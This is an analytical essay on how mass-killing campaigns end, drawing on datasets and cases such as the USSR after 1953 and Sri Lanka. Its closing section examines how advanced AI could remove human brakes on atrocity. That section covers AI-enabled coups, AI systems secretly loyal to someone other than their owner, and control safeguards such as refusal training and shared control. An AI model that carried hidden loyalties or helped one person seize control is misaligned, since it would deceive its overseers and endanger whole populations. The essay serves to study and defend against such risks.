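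In *On Sanction-Goal Justifications* (2017), the group reported five experiments on people subject to an authority's rules. When the authority said that a penalty was there to deter them, people felt distrusted and obeyed the rule less than when it gave no reason or said that offenders deserved the penalty. Together, the two papers' findings form a loop in which power leads to distrust, distrust leads to punishments meant to frighten people, and those punishments make people less cooperative, which gives the powerful person better grounds for distrust. This resembles Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma, in which fear hides disloyalty, except that these experiments suggest being distrusted may also create some disloyalty.

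Nobody in these studies had committed anything like an atrocity. Power caused the effect they found, so the results would also apply to a ruler who had won power peacefully. They support the claim about atrocity only where an atrocity gave the killer more power. The massacres of 1965 did that for Suharto, but he never purged his generals. *Leader Power, Power Stability, and Interpersonal Trust* (2019), a later paper from the same group, linked distrust to power that people feared they might lose. That may help explain why he didn't, since he was secure for most of his rule.

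These experiments are very different from governing a country. The participants mostly made small decisions about strangers, with little at stake, and nobody could overthrow them. A dictator has usually survived years of plots before he first orders a killing, so he may already be far more suspicious than any experiment could make him. He also acts through ministers, police and soldiers, who can resist him or, like Greiser in occupied Poland, go further than he asked.

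The insect experiments probably apply best to people far below the ruler. The students killed the insects themselves because someone in authority had told them to start, and the teenage guards at S-21 were in roughly the same position, whereas Stalin mostly signed lists. If killing by hand makes further killing easier, the effect should be strongest among execution squads and interrogators, and a ruler's security apparatus could become more willing to kill even if the ruler had not changed.

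## How campaigns of mass killing end

Campaigns of mass killing usually end without the perpetrator's defeat. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) studied all 43 atrocities since 1945 in which a government or armed group killed at least 50,000 civilians, and found that 32 ended this way. If every atrocity made the next one more likely without limit, the killing would have stopped only when the perpetrators were defeated.

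### Counting the endings

Most books on genocide give the ending a few paragraphs at the close, a neglect that SSRC's *Genocide and the canon of historical tragedy* calls a remarkable gap. Conley and Hazlett sorted their cases into three types:

| How the killing ended | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As planned: the perpetrators achieved their aims | 16 | 37% |
| Strategic shift: they kept power and pursued the same goals without mass killing | 16 | 37% |
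| Defeat | 11 | 26% |

According to the World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology*, atrocities that ended as planned lasted 3.9 years on average, compared with 7.3 years for the rest. The share that ended as planned has fallen in recent decades, while the share that ended through a strategic shift has grown. Both types of ending fit the view of violence as a tool, since the perpetrators stopped when they had what they wanted or found an easier way to get it.

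The percentages rest on uncertain classifications. In nine of the 43 cases, Conley and Hazlett thought another analyst might reasonably choose a different ending. Researchers may also infer an army's aim partly from when it stopped killing, which can make almost any campaign seem to have ended as planned. Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies* counts an atrocity as over once a perpetrator's killings stay below 5,000 civilians a year for two years, so a government could kill 4,000 civilians in each of those years and still count as having stopped.

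Bellamy (2015), in *When states go bad*, studied only killing by states and reached a similar result. About half of the episodes ended only when the perpetrators decided to stop, usually because they had achieved their goals. He found that foreign armed intervention was extremely rare. Conley and Hazlett attribute four endings mainly to such intervention, three of them involving regime change, and none to neutral peacekeepers.

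These studies rule out escalation without limit. They provide less evidence about whether there is a weaker effect, in which an army that has ended its campaign against one group is still more likely to attack another.

### What makes killers stop

The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* summarises a 2016 book of case studies edited by Bridget Conley-Zilkic (the Conley of the later dataset). According to the book, perpetrators mostly wanted to gain or secure power and seldom aimed to kill every member of the targeted group. In Guatemala, the army's worst massacres of the Maya took place between 1981 and 1983. They ended once the army had moved the survivors into guarded settlements and gained a share of the economy. Bosnia was less clear-cut. The Bosnian Serbs killed far fewer people after 1992, partly because they already held over 70% of the country, but also because their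 own strength was limited and the government's forces resisted.

Defeat stops the people carrying out a mass killing, but it may bring other killers to power. In July 1994, Tutsi-led rebels drove out the Rwandan government that had organised the genocide of the Tutsi. Two years later, Tutsi soldiers fighting for Laurent Kabila's rebellion in Congo killed Hutu refugees there. Harff reports strong suspicions that Kabila knew about the killings and probably approved of them.

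A leader's death can end a campaign that depended on him, as it did in the Soviet Union in 1953. But killing can stop while the leader is still alive. Harff dates the end of the Cultural Revolution killings in China to March 1975, about eighteen months before Mao died. The World Peace Foundation also found cases in which a change of leader seemed only to signal a decision the regime had already made.

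Splits in the elite have unpredictable effects on mass killing. The researcher Alex de Waal found that the danger in Sudan was greatest when the central government and provincial commanders both gained from mass violence, and that killing fell when they stopped cooperating. In 2023, however, the split between Burhan and Hemedti started a war, and Hemedti's RSF massacred the Masalit within weeks. A split probably restrains killing only when neither side can carry it out alone.

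The people who do the killing can also refuse, tire or demand more money. In 2007 Hemedti mutinied over unpaid wages, until the government paid him to return. But leaders can replace reluctant killers or change how the killing is done. In 1965 Indonesia's army replaced commanders who held back, and Himmler looked for other ways to kill after he was told that shooting women and children distressed his men. Refusal is therefore most effective when it spreads faster than leaders can find replacements.

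Mass killing sometimes slows when the perpetrators need their victims' labour. By early 1942 about two million Soviet prisoners of war had died in German hands, most of them from hunger, cold and disease. Germany was by then short of workers, and Hitler had agreed to use the prisoners in mines and factories. Their death rate fell that spring, although many more died later. Germany still needed workers in 1943, but Himmler ordered the shooting of Jewish labourers around Lublin because he feared a revolt more than he valued their work.

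Outsiders can make mass killing harder to sustain. When militias attacked East Timor after its vote for independence in 1999, foreign governments pressed Indonesia to accept an Australian-led force, and the killing soon stopped. The Timorese had spent years building an international network of supporters. Papua also wanted to leave Indonesia but had no comparable support, and it remained under Indonesian control. Larger foreign forces do not always reduce violence more. In Darfur, de Waal credits a ceasefire and a small group of African Union monitors with helping to reduce the violence, but violence did not fall when a much larger UN force arrived.

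Bellamy recommends changing the perpetrators' incentives and encouraging dissent among them. He accepts that this may mean guaranteeing a murderous government's core interests, which feels immoral but might save lives. The government might also learn from such a deal that it can benefit from massacres, which could make another atrocity more likely. Hemedti's rise after the first Darfur campaign shows how dangerous that lesson can be.

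### Crises that stopped short

A list of endings leaves out the conflicts that never led to genocide or politicide, which made up most of the crises Harff compared. In *Retreating from the Brink* (2012), the political scientist Scott Straus argues that theories of genocide concentrate on what escalates violence and neglect what restrains it.

Straus's *Making and Unmaking Nations* compares African countries where genocide happened with others where it could have happened but did not. Of the countries that avoided genocide, Mali is the most useful for studying whether one atrocity leads to others, because its army had already begun killing civilians. Tuareg rebels took up arms in the north in 1990, and soldiers responded by massacring Tuareg and Arab civilians. Alpha Oumar Konaré, elected president in 1992, kept negotiating, and in 1996 the two sides burned about 3,000 weapons in Timbuktu.

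Straus attributes much of the difference to how leaders had defined the nation long before the crisis. Mali's leaders had described it as a country of many peoples, so Konaré could present a settlement with the Tuareg as loyalty to the nation. In Rwanda, leaders had identified the state with the Hutu majority, which made the Tutsi look like outsiders.

After rebels seized the north of Côte d'Ivoire in 2002, government forces and militias killed northerners and immigrants. The killing may have stayed limited partly because the country's cocoa farms depended on workers from those groups, and partly because the first president, Félix Houphouët-Boigny, had built his rule on cooperation between ethnic groups. But French and UN troops also stood between the two armies, so it is difficult to say how much either factor contributed.

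Straus's explanation is easier to test than many accounts of ideology, because researchers can check what leaders said before anyone knew how the crisis would turn out. But it rests on few cases, and a tradition of restraint can fail, as it did in Mali. In March 2022 Malian soldiers and Russian mercenaries killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura, by the UN's estimate. Soldiers had overthrown three governments since 2012, and the main victims were Fulani, whom the army associated with jihadist groups.

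### The Soviet Union after March 1953

Stalin's successors began dismantling his terror within weeks of his death. Beria, who again controlled the police, made the first changes. He told his colleagues that the camps held about 2.5 million people, of whom only some 220,000 were especially dangerous to the state. On 27 March the government announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners. It covered people with sentences of up to five years, along with many mothers, minors, old people and invalids. Most political prisoners had longer sentences and stayed in the camps. A week later the government cleared the doctors, and Beria banned the torture of suspects.

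His colleagues still feared Beria because he controlled the police and could arrest any of them. On 26 June, Khrushchev and the others had army officers seize him at a meeting of the leadership. They then used Stalin's methods against him, falsely accusing him of spying for Britain, trying him in secret and having him and six associates shot in December.

After that, the leaders stopped killing rivals at the top. In 1957 Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich tried to remove Khrushchev and failed. Stalin would almost certainly have had them killed. Khrushchev made Molotov ambassador to Mongolia and sent Malenkov to run a power station in Kazakhstan. When Khrushchev's own colleagues overthrew him in 1964, they gave him a pension.

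According to the Wilson Center's *Robust Revolution to Retiring Revolution*, the historian Amir Weiner describes a broad consensus among Stalin's heirs to keep the one-party dictatorship and the planned economy but give up mass terror. They gave up terror largely to protect themselves, since each had seen colleagues disappear and none could be confident of controlling a new purge. Macmillan's *The Soviet Union Struggles to Move Beyond Stalin* adds that they recognised how widely people feared and hated the terror, and that the economy was in trouble. The forced-labour camps were costly to guard and produced little.

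The men who made these decisions, including Khrushchev, had taken part in the killing. When their interests changed, they were able to break any habit of killing they had acquired, and much of the old police force obeyed the new orders. This is strong evidence against the idea that a security apparatus accustomed to mass killing will keep killing on its own. It fits better with the view that the terror depended on Stalin, though it can't show whether the terror had changed him.

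Repression continued at a lower level. In 1954 troops used tanks to crush a prisoners' uprising at the Kengir camp, and in 1962 soldiers in Novocherkassk shot into a crowd protesting against food prices, killing about two dozen people. The police relied more on warnings, dismissals and, later, psychiatric hospitals. Large-scale killing resumed only abroad. *Mass Atrocities and Armed Conflict* (Bellamy 2011) lists 20,000 to 25,000 Afghan civilians killed by Soviet forces between 1979 and 1985. A different group of leaders had ordered the invasion of Afghanistan, 26 years after Stalin's death.

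### Sri Lanka, 1989–90

The JVP, the Marxist movement that Sri Lanka's government destroyed in 1989–90, had rebelled once before, in 1971. The army suppressed that uprising, and the state jailed the movement's leader, Rohana Wijeweera. A new government released him in 1977, and he ran for president in 1982.

An earlier atrocity helped turn the JVP back into an armed enemy. In July 1983, mobs, some of them helped by politicians and police, murdered hundreds of Tamils, and possibly as many as 3,000. The government blamed the JVP, apparently without evidence, and banned it. The party had been contesting elections, but the ban shut it out of legal politics and it went underground. It might have rebelled again anyway, since it was furious about the Indian troops who arrived in 1987 under an agreement to end the Tamil war.

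According to Harff, the government authorised death squads of soldiers and police in September 1988 but limited their use at first. It tried to negotiate, but the JVP refused, and in July 1989 the government removed the limits. The JVP then threatened to kill the families of soldiers and police who did not desert, which gave death squad members a personal reason to destroy the JVP. Soldiers captured and killed Wijeweera in November, and the rest of the leadership was gone by the end of January.

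Some of the violence served no military purpose. In Embilipitiya, soldiers abducted more than two dozen schoolboys, and a court later convicted the headmaster, whose son had quarrelled with some of the boys. Local men were evidently using the death squads to pursue private grudges, as informers had used the Gestapo. But the killing fell sharply once the government had won, so this kind of abuse did not keep the campaign going.

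Killings continued after January 1990, the date given for the campaign's end. In February a death squad murdered Richard de Zoysa, a well-known journalist. In June the war against the Tamil Tigers resumed after the Tigers captured and killed hundreds of policemen. Security forces in the east then killed Tamil civilians and made thousands disappear. President Ranasinghe Premadasa was in office throughout. Tamil civilians were new targets for his campaign, but the state had been fighting Tamil separatists since 1983. The war probably explains most of this violence, though the security forces had just learned in the south that nobody would punish them for disappearances.

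The JVP began contesting elections again in 1994, and its leader, Anura Kumara Dissanayake, became president in 2024. The government had not needed to kill everyone who sympathised with the insurgency in order to end it.

### Less killing, or less repression?

A fall in killing can mean that repression has worked. Guatemala's army no longer needed large massacres once it had secured its position, and the peace agreement of the 1990s left the Maya as marginalised as before. The World Peace Foundation argues that governments also learned how much violence foreign powers would tolerate and kept below that level. Davenport and Appel therefore study repression as a whole, from mass arrests to killing, and point out in *Stopping state repression* (2022) that Bellamy's study covers only a small part of that range.

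Data on whether the same rulers start killing again are poor. Conley and Hazlett record whether more than 5,000 further civilians died within two years of an ending, but they don't separate killings by new perpetrators from killings of new groups by the old one. A rough alternative is to compare the dates on Harff's list with rulers' terms in office. In about twenty of her 37 episodes, the ruler was still in power a year after the episode ended. Three of those rulers, Mao, Suharto and Sudan's Jaafar Nimeiri, later presided over another episode on the list.

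That is about one in seven, which is probably too low because Harff treats a long campaign with pauses as a single episode and leaves out some later massacres, such as the killing of protesters in Burma in 1988, when Ne Win still dominated the government. The gaps between episodes were also long, at more than six years for Mao, nine for Suharto and eleven for Nimeiri.

Nimeiri inherited the war in southern Sudan when he seized power in 1969. He ended it in 1972 by granting the south its own regional government, and the peace mostly held for a decade. In 1983, after prospectors found oil in the south, he abolished that government and imposed Islamic law on the whole country. The war that followed killed about two million people, by Harff's figures, and continued for twenty years after Nimeiri's rule ended.

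## What advanced AI would change

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out mass killings. Himmler looked for new methods when shooting women and children distressed his men, Hemedti's fighters mutinied over unpaid wages, and Indonesia's army had to replace commanders who held back. Sufficiently advanced AI might do the work of soldiers, officials and informers without these problems. No government has AI this capable in 2026, so the evidence consists of arguments, older cases and the much weaker systems now in use.

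### Which brakes depend on people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the main argument. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which gives them some power. With advanced AI, he could replace them with systems that obey only him, and later replace the allies who helped him. Strikes would achieve little because AI could do the strikers' jobs. Forethought describes people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history, and warns that giving one person so much power could lead to atrocities.

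The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. If the robots still need human mechanics, the ruler still depends on some people, though far fewer than Stalin did.

| What slows or stops mass killing | Why it works | If all forces obey one ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, exhaustion or mutiny | The killers have to go on agreeing | Disappears |
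| A split in the elite | Each side commands people of its own | Disappears, unless several people control separate systems |
| The need for victims' labour | Dead people can't work | Mostly disappears |
| Protests and strikes | The ruler needs the public's cooperation | Much weaker |
| The ruler's death | His heirs want something else | Depends on whom the systems obey next |
| Foreign pressure or invasion | Outsiders can make killing costly or impossible | Remains, unless the ruler has a decisive strategic advantage |
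| Success, or a cheaper method | The ruler no longer gains from killing | Remains |

Most of the perpetrators whom Conley and Hazlett studied stopped mass killing because they had achieved their aims or had switched to less lethal methods. AI would probably change this reason for stopping less than any other. But some of those who switched probably did so because people resisted or refused to cooperate, which made killing harder, and a ruler with AI forces would feel less of that pressure.

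Perfectly obedient forces would also prevent some violence, because they would carry out the killing a ruler ordered and no more. Eichmann carried on after Himmler tried to stop the murder of the Jews late in 1944, which a loyal machine would not have done. Stalin's regional tribunals passed more death sentences than their quotas allowed, and Sri Lankan soldiers used death squads to settle private quarrels.

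Advanced AI would have a mixed effect on habituation. Machines wouldn't grow crueller with practice, as the teenage guards at S-21 did. But a government that had built a system for finding and seizing one group could aim it at another by changing a few settings. A small example is China's covid health codes, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status that decided whether they could travel. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red in 2022 to keep them from travelling to a protest. The officials could do this without a new police force and without hating or fearing the depositors more than before.

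### Heirs and outside comparison

A ruler's death has ended some of the worst campaigns, and AI might weaken that check too. *The totalitarian threat* (2008), which the economist Bryan Caplan wrote before today's AI systems existed, examined whether a totalitarian world order could last. In extracts posted at Econlib (2005), he notes that killing fell greatly after Stalin's death and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao's. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, agrees that both successions brought more reform-minded leaders to power.

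Caplan thought that the heirs of totalitarian leaders lose their conviction because of what they learn about the rest of the world. A totalitarian state that isolates itself falls behind its rivals, but if it stays in contact with them, its future leaders see how other people live and become demoralised. He concluded that the greatest technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and that the greatest political danger is movement towards world government, which would leave no other countries for comparison.

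Caplan (Econlib, 2010) argued more bluntly that the Soviet Union fell because Mikhail Gorbachev's generation was not ruthless enough. He wrote that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and kept power.

North Korea is an awkward case for the theory. Power there has passed from father to son twice without major reform, even though neighboring South Korea is far richer. Caplan has discussed whether family succession lets a founder train a suitably brutal heir. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a reader called Alcorn replies that such traits may skip a generation and that a family offers few candidates. The theory also leaves out fear, a simpler motive. Stalin's heirs gave up terror largely because each feared becoming its next victim.

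AI could weaken both motives. An heir who inherited forces loyal only to him would have no powerful colleagues to fear, which would remove one reason to give up terror. If his predecessor had conquered or outlasted every rival state, he would also have no foreign example to unsettle him. Forethought adds that rulers might use AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. The heir's doubts might then not matter, because the systems would still be following his predecessor's instructions.

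### Would a secure ruler kill less?

There is a good case for the opposite prediction, that advanced AI would lead rulers to kill fewer people. Stalin and Pol Pot killed many of their victims because they feared plots and invasions. A ruler whose army can't mutiny doesn't have to fear a coup, and if he also has accurate information, he knows that most suspects are harmless. In the Gregory–Schröder–Sonin model of Stalin's police, a ruler who is secure enough in power kills nobody, however inaccurate his police are. Suharto was secure for most of his rule and never purged his generals.

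But AI would lower the cost of killing as well as the danger from enemies. Suppose a ruler cares only about his own safety and thinks that a suspect is a real enemy with probability *s*. A real enemy left alone would do him harm *H*, and killing a suspect costs him *c*, which includes the effort, the lost labour and the anger of survivors. He kills when

$$sH>c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s>\frac{c}{H}$$

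The invented numbers below show how far the result depends on which quantity changes more:

| Situation | Harm from a real enemy (*H*) | Cost of killing a suspect (*c*) | He kills if the chance of guilt is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler who depends on people | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| AI makes him safer | 10 | 10 | 100%, so he never kills |
| AI makes killing cheaper | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| AI does both | 10 | 0.1 | 1% |

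In the last row, each enemy is a tenth as dangerous to the ruler as before, but he kills people he would once have left alone. The hopeful prediction holds if AI reduces the danger from enemies faster than it reduces the drawbacks of killing them, or if it removes the danger completely.

AI would also make it easier for the ruler to watch or confine suspects instead of killing them. If that protected him equally well, he would gain nothing by killing them. Surveillance may partly explain why mass detention in Xinjiang did not become mass killing.

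He would also have to believe he was secure. Forethought warns that developers could build AI systems that appear to serve their owner but are secretly loyal to someone else. Such a system might pass every test until it betrayed him. A ruler surrounded by these systems would face a new version of the dictator's dilemma, since good behaviour would be as weak a sign of loyalty as applause was for Nero. He might suspect the engineers who built them, or anyone able to hack into them. A purge of engineers would have far fewer victims than Stalin's purge of the party, but it would come from the same kind of fear.

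### Victims who threatened nobody

The patients whom T4's doctors gassed could not have overthrown Hitler, who was popular and secure when he approved the programme, so protecting his rule can't have been the reason for killing them. Ideology and the wish to save money and hospital space explain the murders much better.

The formula can include such motives. Let *v* be the value that a ruler places on a death for reasons other than his safety. He now kills when

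$$sH+v>c$$

If *v* is greater than *c*, the ruler kills even when *s* is zero, so proof that the victim is harmless makes no difference. With *v* at 1 and the costs in the table, a ruler who depended on people would spare someone he knew to be harmless, because killing would cost him 10. If AI cut that cost to 0.1, he would kill. A weak ideological preference that had never led to murder could then do so.

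Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* says that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the last century, and that only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to keep power. It says the rest mainly served to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. Totals this large usually include famine deaths, which historians disagree about whether rulers intended, and nobody can measure exactly how much brutality a ruler needed. Even so, making rulers more secure would do little for victims whose deaths had nothing to do with security. And the small fraction of deaths that did help rulers keep power could still be several million.

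Security and ideological motives are often hard to separate. The Nazis described Jews as a mortal danger to Germany, so ideology created the supposed threat. Better surveillance would not have corrected this belief. Jäger's unit shot thousands of Jewish children in Kaunas, and nobody had accused any individual child of anything that data could have disproved.

### Better information or worse beliefs

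Better information could save lives when a ruler suspects people of particular acts. An AI system could check an alibi, detect that a confession contradicted phone records, or find that two informers were repeating the same rumour. Stalin's police had no good way to do this for hundreds of thousands of suspects, and little wish to. Fear of a superior's anger when a suspect turns out to be innocent might also sway a human investigator, but it need not affect an AI system.

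Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI can reinforce an authoritarian government's ideology and fantasies instead of correcting them. Officials whose careers depend on the figures supply distorted data. Machine learning then adds its own errors, and a dictatorship has few independent journalists or courts to point them out. *The Skynet That Failed* (2019) connects this to an older problem in government, in which the state builds its view of the world into its records and then relies on those records to decide how to act.

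A hypothetical example shows how the error can grow. Two districts have 10,000 people each, and in each district 100 are plotting against the government. The police distrust the first district, so they search 4,500 people there and only 500 in the second. They find 45 plotters in the first and 5 in the second. A system that learns from the number of arrests will rate the first district nine times as dangerous and recommend even more searches there. If it compared arrests with searches, it would find the same rate, 1%, in both. This correction is easy, but someone has to be willing to tell the ruler that he was wrong about the first district. Even this correction fails if the police use torture, because they can get a false confession from almost every search.

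*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes the best evidence for the pessimistic view, a study by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, with a model that a Chinese company uses to detect politically sensitive content. Because people censor themselves, their posts were a poor guide to what they might say in a crisis. Adding more Weibo data hardly improved the model, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it considerably.

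Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments depend on freer societies for accurate information. If he is right, a ruler who dominated the whole world would lose this source, along with the foreign examples that Caplan thought unsettled a ruler's heirs. But the study tested a censorship model, and the more accurate model censored better. It did not test a system for choosing whom to arrest, where accurate information would help innocent suspects only if the ruler wanted to spare them.

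Farrell calls the earlier article's arguments "plausibility claims". One reader of his post objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion, and that reports from local officials have been enough. This is a fair objection to the idea that bad information will bring dictators down, but people the government wrongly suspects may be worse off if the government can survive its mistakes.

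Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that even with better AI, a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", because real opponents are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials manipulate the numbers. A government must therefore either arrest many innocent people or miss opponents. This trade-off is real, but it doesn't mean the errors must stay large. A system that combined several independent kinds of evidence would make far fewer false accusations than the one in the Xinjiang example.

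This account also relies on a constraint on rulers that AI might weaken. China's government loosened its covid controls in December 2022, soon after protests in many cities and amid growing economic strain. False accusations harmed the government because angry people could protest and an exhausted economy could stall. A ruler who needed neither public consent nor human labour could keep making the same errors for much longer.

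### What kind of person would have this power

A ruler who depended on nobody would be freer to follow his own wishes, kind or cruel, so his character would matter more than that of any earlier dictator. With an automated economy he could feed and house everyone for a tiny share of what it produced, so even a slight concern for other people might be enough to give them good lives. But he could indulge a slight taste for cruelty just as easily.

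*What is malevolence?*, an essay by David Althaus and co-authors, defines malevolence as a tendency to place no value, or negative value, on other people's well-being. It estimates that psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect at least about 2% of the population. It argues that people with such traits are plausibly more eager to gain power and better at getting and keeping it, which is reason to expect them to be over-represented among the powerful.

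The effect could be large. If 2% of people are malevolent and each is ten times as likely as anyone else to reach the top, the malevolent share of those at the top is

$$\frac{0.02\times10}{0.02\times10+0.98}\approx 17\%$$

With a factor of five, it is about 9%. Nobody knows the true factor, and the essay doesn't claim to have measured it. One reason it might be small, according to the essay, is that psychopathy tends to go with impulsiveness and a lack of long-term goals, which would make a conspiracy less likely to succeed.

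The essay's survey figures also call for caution. Of more than 37,000 people who answered one set of questions, over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to suffer as well. But agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences for the respondent, and most of these people will never torture anybody. The essay stresses that such traits lie on a continuum and that sorting people into "malevolent" and "normal" leads to mistakes.

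*What is malevolence?* argues that malevolent traits are often hard to detect, that narcissists can be charming at first, and that cruelty can coexist with sincere beliefs. This is a reply to critics who doubt that malevolent people could rise so far, since others would notice and distrust them. Stalin probably had several malevolent traits, but he had also risked his life and gone to prison for communism before the revolution, so a voter or colleague who looked only for selfishness would have missed him.

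Fanatics are dangerous because they are certain that their cause is right, hate those who stand in its way and accept any means of defeating them. They may be personally honest and ready to die for their beliefs. Caplan thinks violent politics favours such people, writing at Econlib that "revolutions select for bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers". The route to power through AI could be different, since Forethought expects the main risk to come from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Elections and company boards favour ambitious people, but they don't usually require candidates to have used violence.

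Another objection is that the imbalance of power matters more than anyone's beliefs. The Mongols and the European colonial powers killed enormous numbers of people largely because they could, and might have done so even without fanaticism. Those who emphasize character reply that the United States was overwhelmingly powerful from about 1990 to 2015, and that wars between states were rare in those years. But the Rwandan genocide and the first campaign in Darfur also happened then, so American power prevented much less killing within states.

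Both sides have a point, but the critics' concern about the future is harder to answer. A kind ruler may change, or hand his forces to someone who isn't kind, and if nobody else has any power, nobody can correct a later mistake. For the same reason, if a first atrocity made a ruler worse, nobody could restrain him from committing others. But a ruler who was cruel from the start could commit many atrocities without the first one leading to the rest.

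### Government use of AI in 2026

Governments already use AI to choose people for investigation, arrest or attack. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems:

- number-plate cameras in the United States
- police vans with live facial recognition in Britain
- SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam tested on welfare applications
- Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza
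- the policing platform in Xinjiang
- Sfera, the facial-recognition system in the Moscow metro

They found that democracies and dictatorships shared many of the features that make abuse possible, although they had expected sharp differences. These features included data that agencies had collected for administration and then used for policing, gaps in the law, and staff who did not carry out the checks meant to keep a human in control. The comparison covers design and operation, and does not mean that welfare checks in Amsterdam did as much harm as internment in Xinjiang.

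Human control can become a formality even when a person approves every decision. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name from the AI system Lavender before authorising a strike. The army denied relying on a machine to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target independently. If the officers were right, people still approved the strikes but had largely stopped restraining them.

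Cameras in the Moscow metro helped police find Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, but Russia had stopped recognising the court's authority the year before.

Events in Iran show that governments are still far from being able to repress a population without people to do it. The authorities installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code, but many continued to break it. When huge protests spread to all 31 provinces in January 2026, the cameras did not contain them. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Governments have long brought in foreign fighters to get round soldiers' reluctance to shoot their neighbours, and armed robots would get round it more completely.

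Companies that supply AI can also refuse some uses of it, and a dispute in the United States in early 2026 tested how well this works. The Defense Department wanted its suppliers to allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department said it had no plans for unlawful surveillance, and that elected governments and the law, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use a product.

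On 27 February President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department that it said included similar limits. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, and further litigation followed.

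The dispute shows that a supplier can impose consequences on a government that oversteps a limit, at least where courts are independent, but also that a government can quickly switch to another supplier. A government that trained its own models, or used ones that anyone can download, would not need a company's permission.

### Machines that refuse, and shared control

Forethought proposes building some of the lost human reluctance into AI systems. Developers would train them to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and independent auditors would check them for secret loyalties. Today's military systems only follow instructions, so their human operators have to keep within the law. Without those operators, the systems themselves would sometimes have to refuse an order, even when a commander insisted it was legal.

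Requiring AI systems to follow the written law might have stopped some past atrocities but not others. Hitler authorised T4 in a secret note, but killing patients remained a crime under German law, so a system that followed the law might have refused to take part. Order No. 00447, however, came from the highest authority in the Soviet Union. In Xinjiang, the regional government changed its rules in October 2018 to authorise camps that had already been running for more than a year. A ruler who controls the legislature can make nearly anything lawful, so the machines would also need limits that no later law could remove. Somebody would have to choose those limits, and an army might reasonably worry that its weapons would refuse a legitimate order during a war.

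A ruler could also deceive AI systems. Many of the hospital staff who filled in T4's questionnaire did not know its purpose, and an AI system asked to count patients unfit for work might likewise have no reason to refuse. In 1965, Indonesia's army told its helpers that communists were about to rise up and murder them. An AI system that received only the army's information could not have found out that this was false.

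The alternative is to divide control so that no single person commands enough force. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, and that companies share their most advanced capabilities with several parties. If three people must approve an order and each would approve an atrocity half the time, all three would approve it only one time in eight, provided they decide independently. Stalin's troikas also had three members, but they approved hundreds of thousands of death sentences because all three answered to Moscow.

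Buying AI systems from several suppliers prevents one company from controlling an army through a hidden loyalty, but it also makes it easier to replace a company that refuses an order. This safeguard works best if the suppliers agree on the same limits, or if the law sets limits for all of them.

Oversight can also exist mainly on paper, through accountability procedures that nobody really enforces, which Sania and colleagues call "symbolic safeguards". In some countries, supervision of AI serves the government's own control. Since 2022, China has required major platforms to register details of algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which helps the state manage dissent rather than limit its own power.

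Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards while taking control. It still thinks they would help, because some would be hard for one person to remove, and because a leader who never sees an easy opportunity to take control may never try. Its proposals are mainly for democracies, where legislatures and courts can insist on them before machines replace the people who might refuse orders. A dictator already in power has little reason to buy an army that can refuse his orders.
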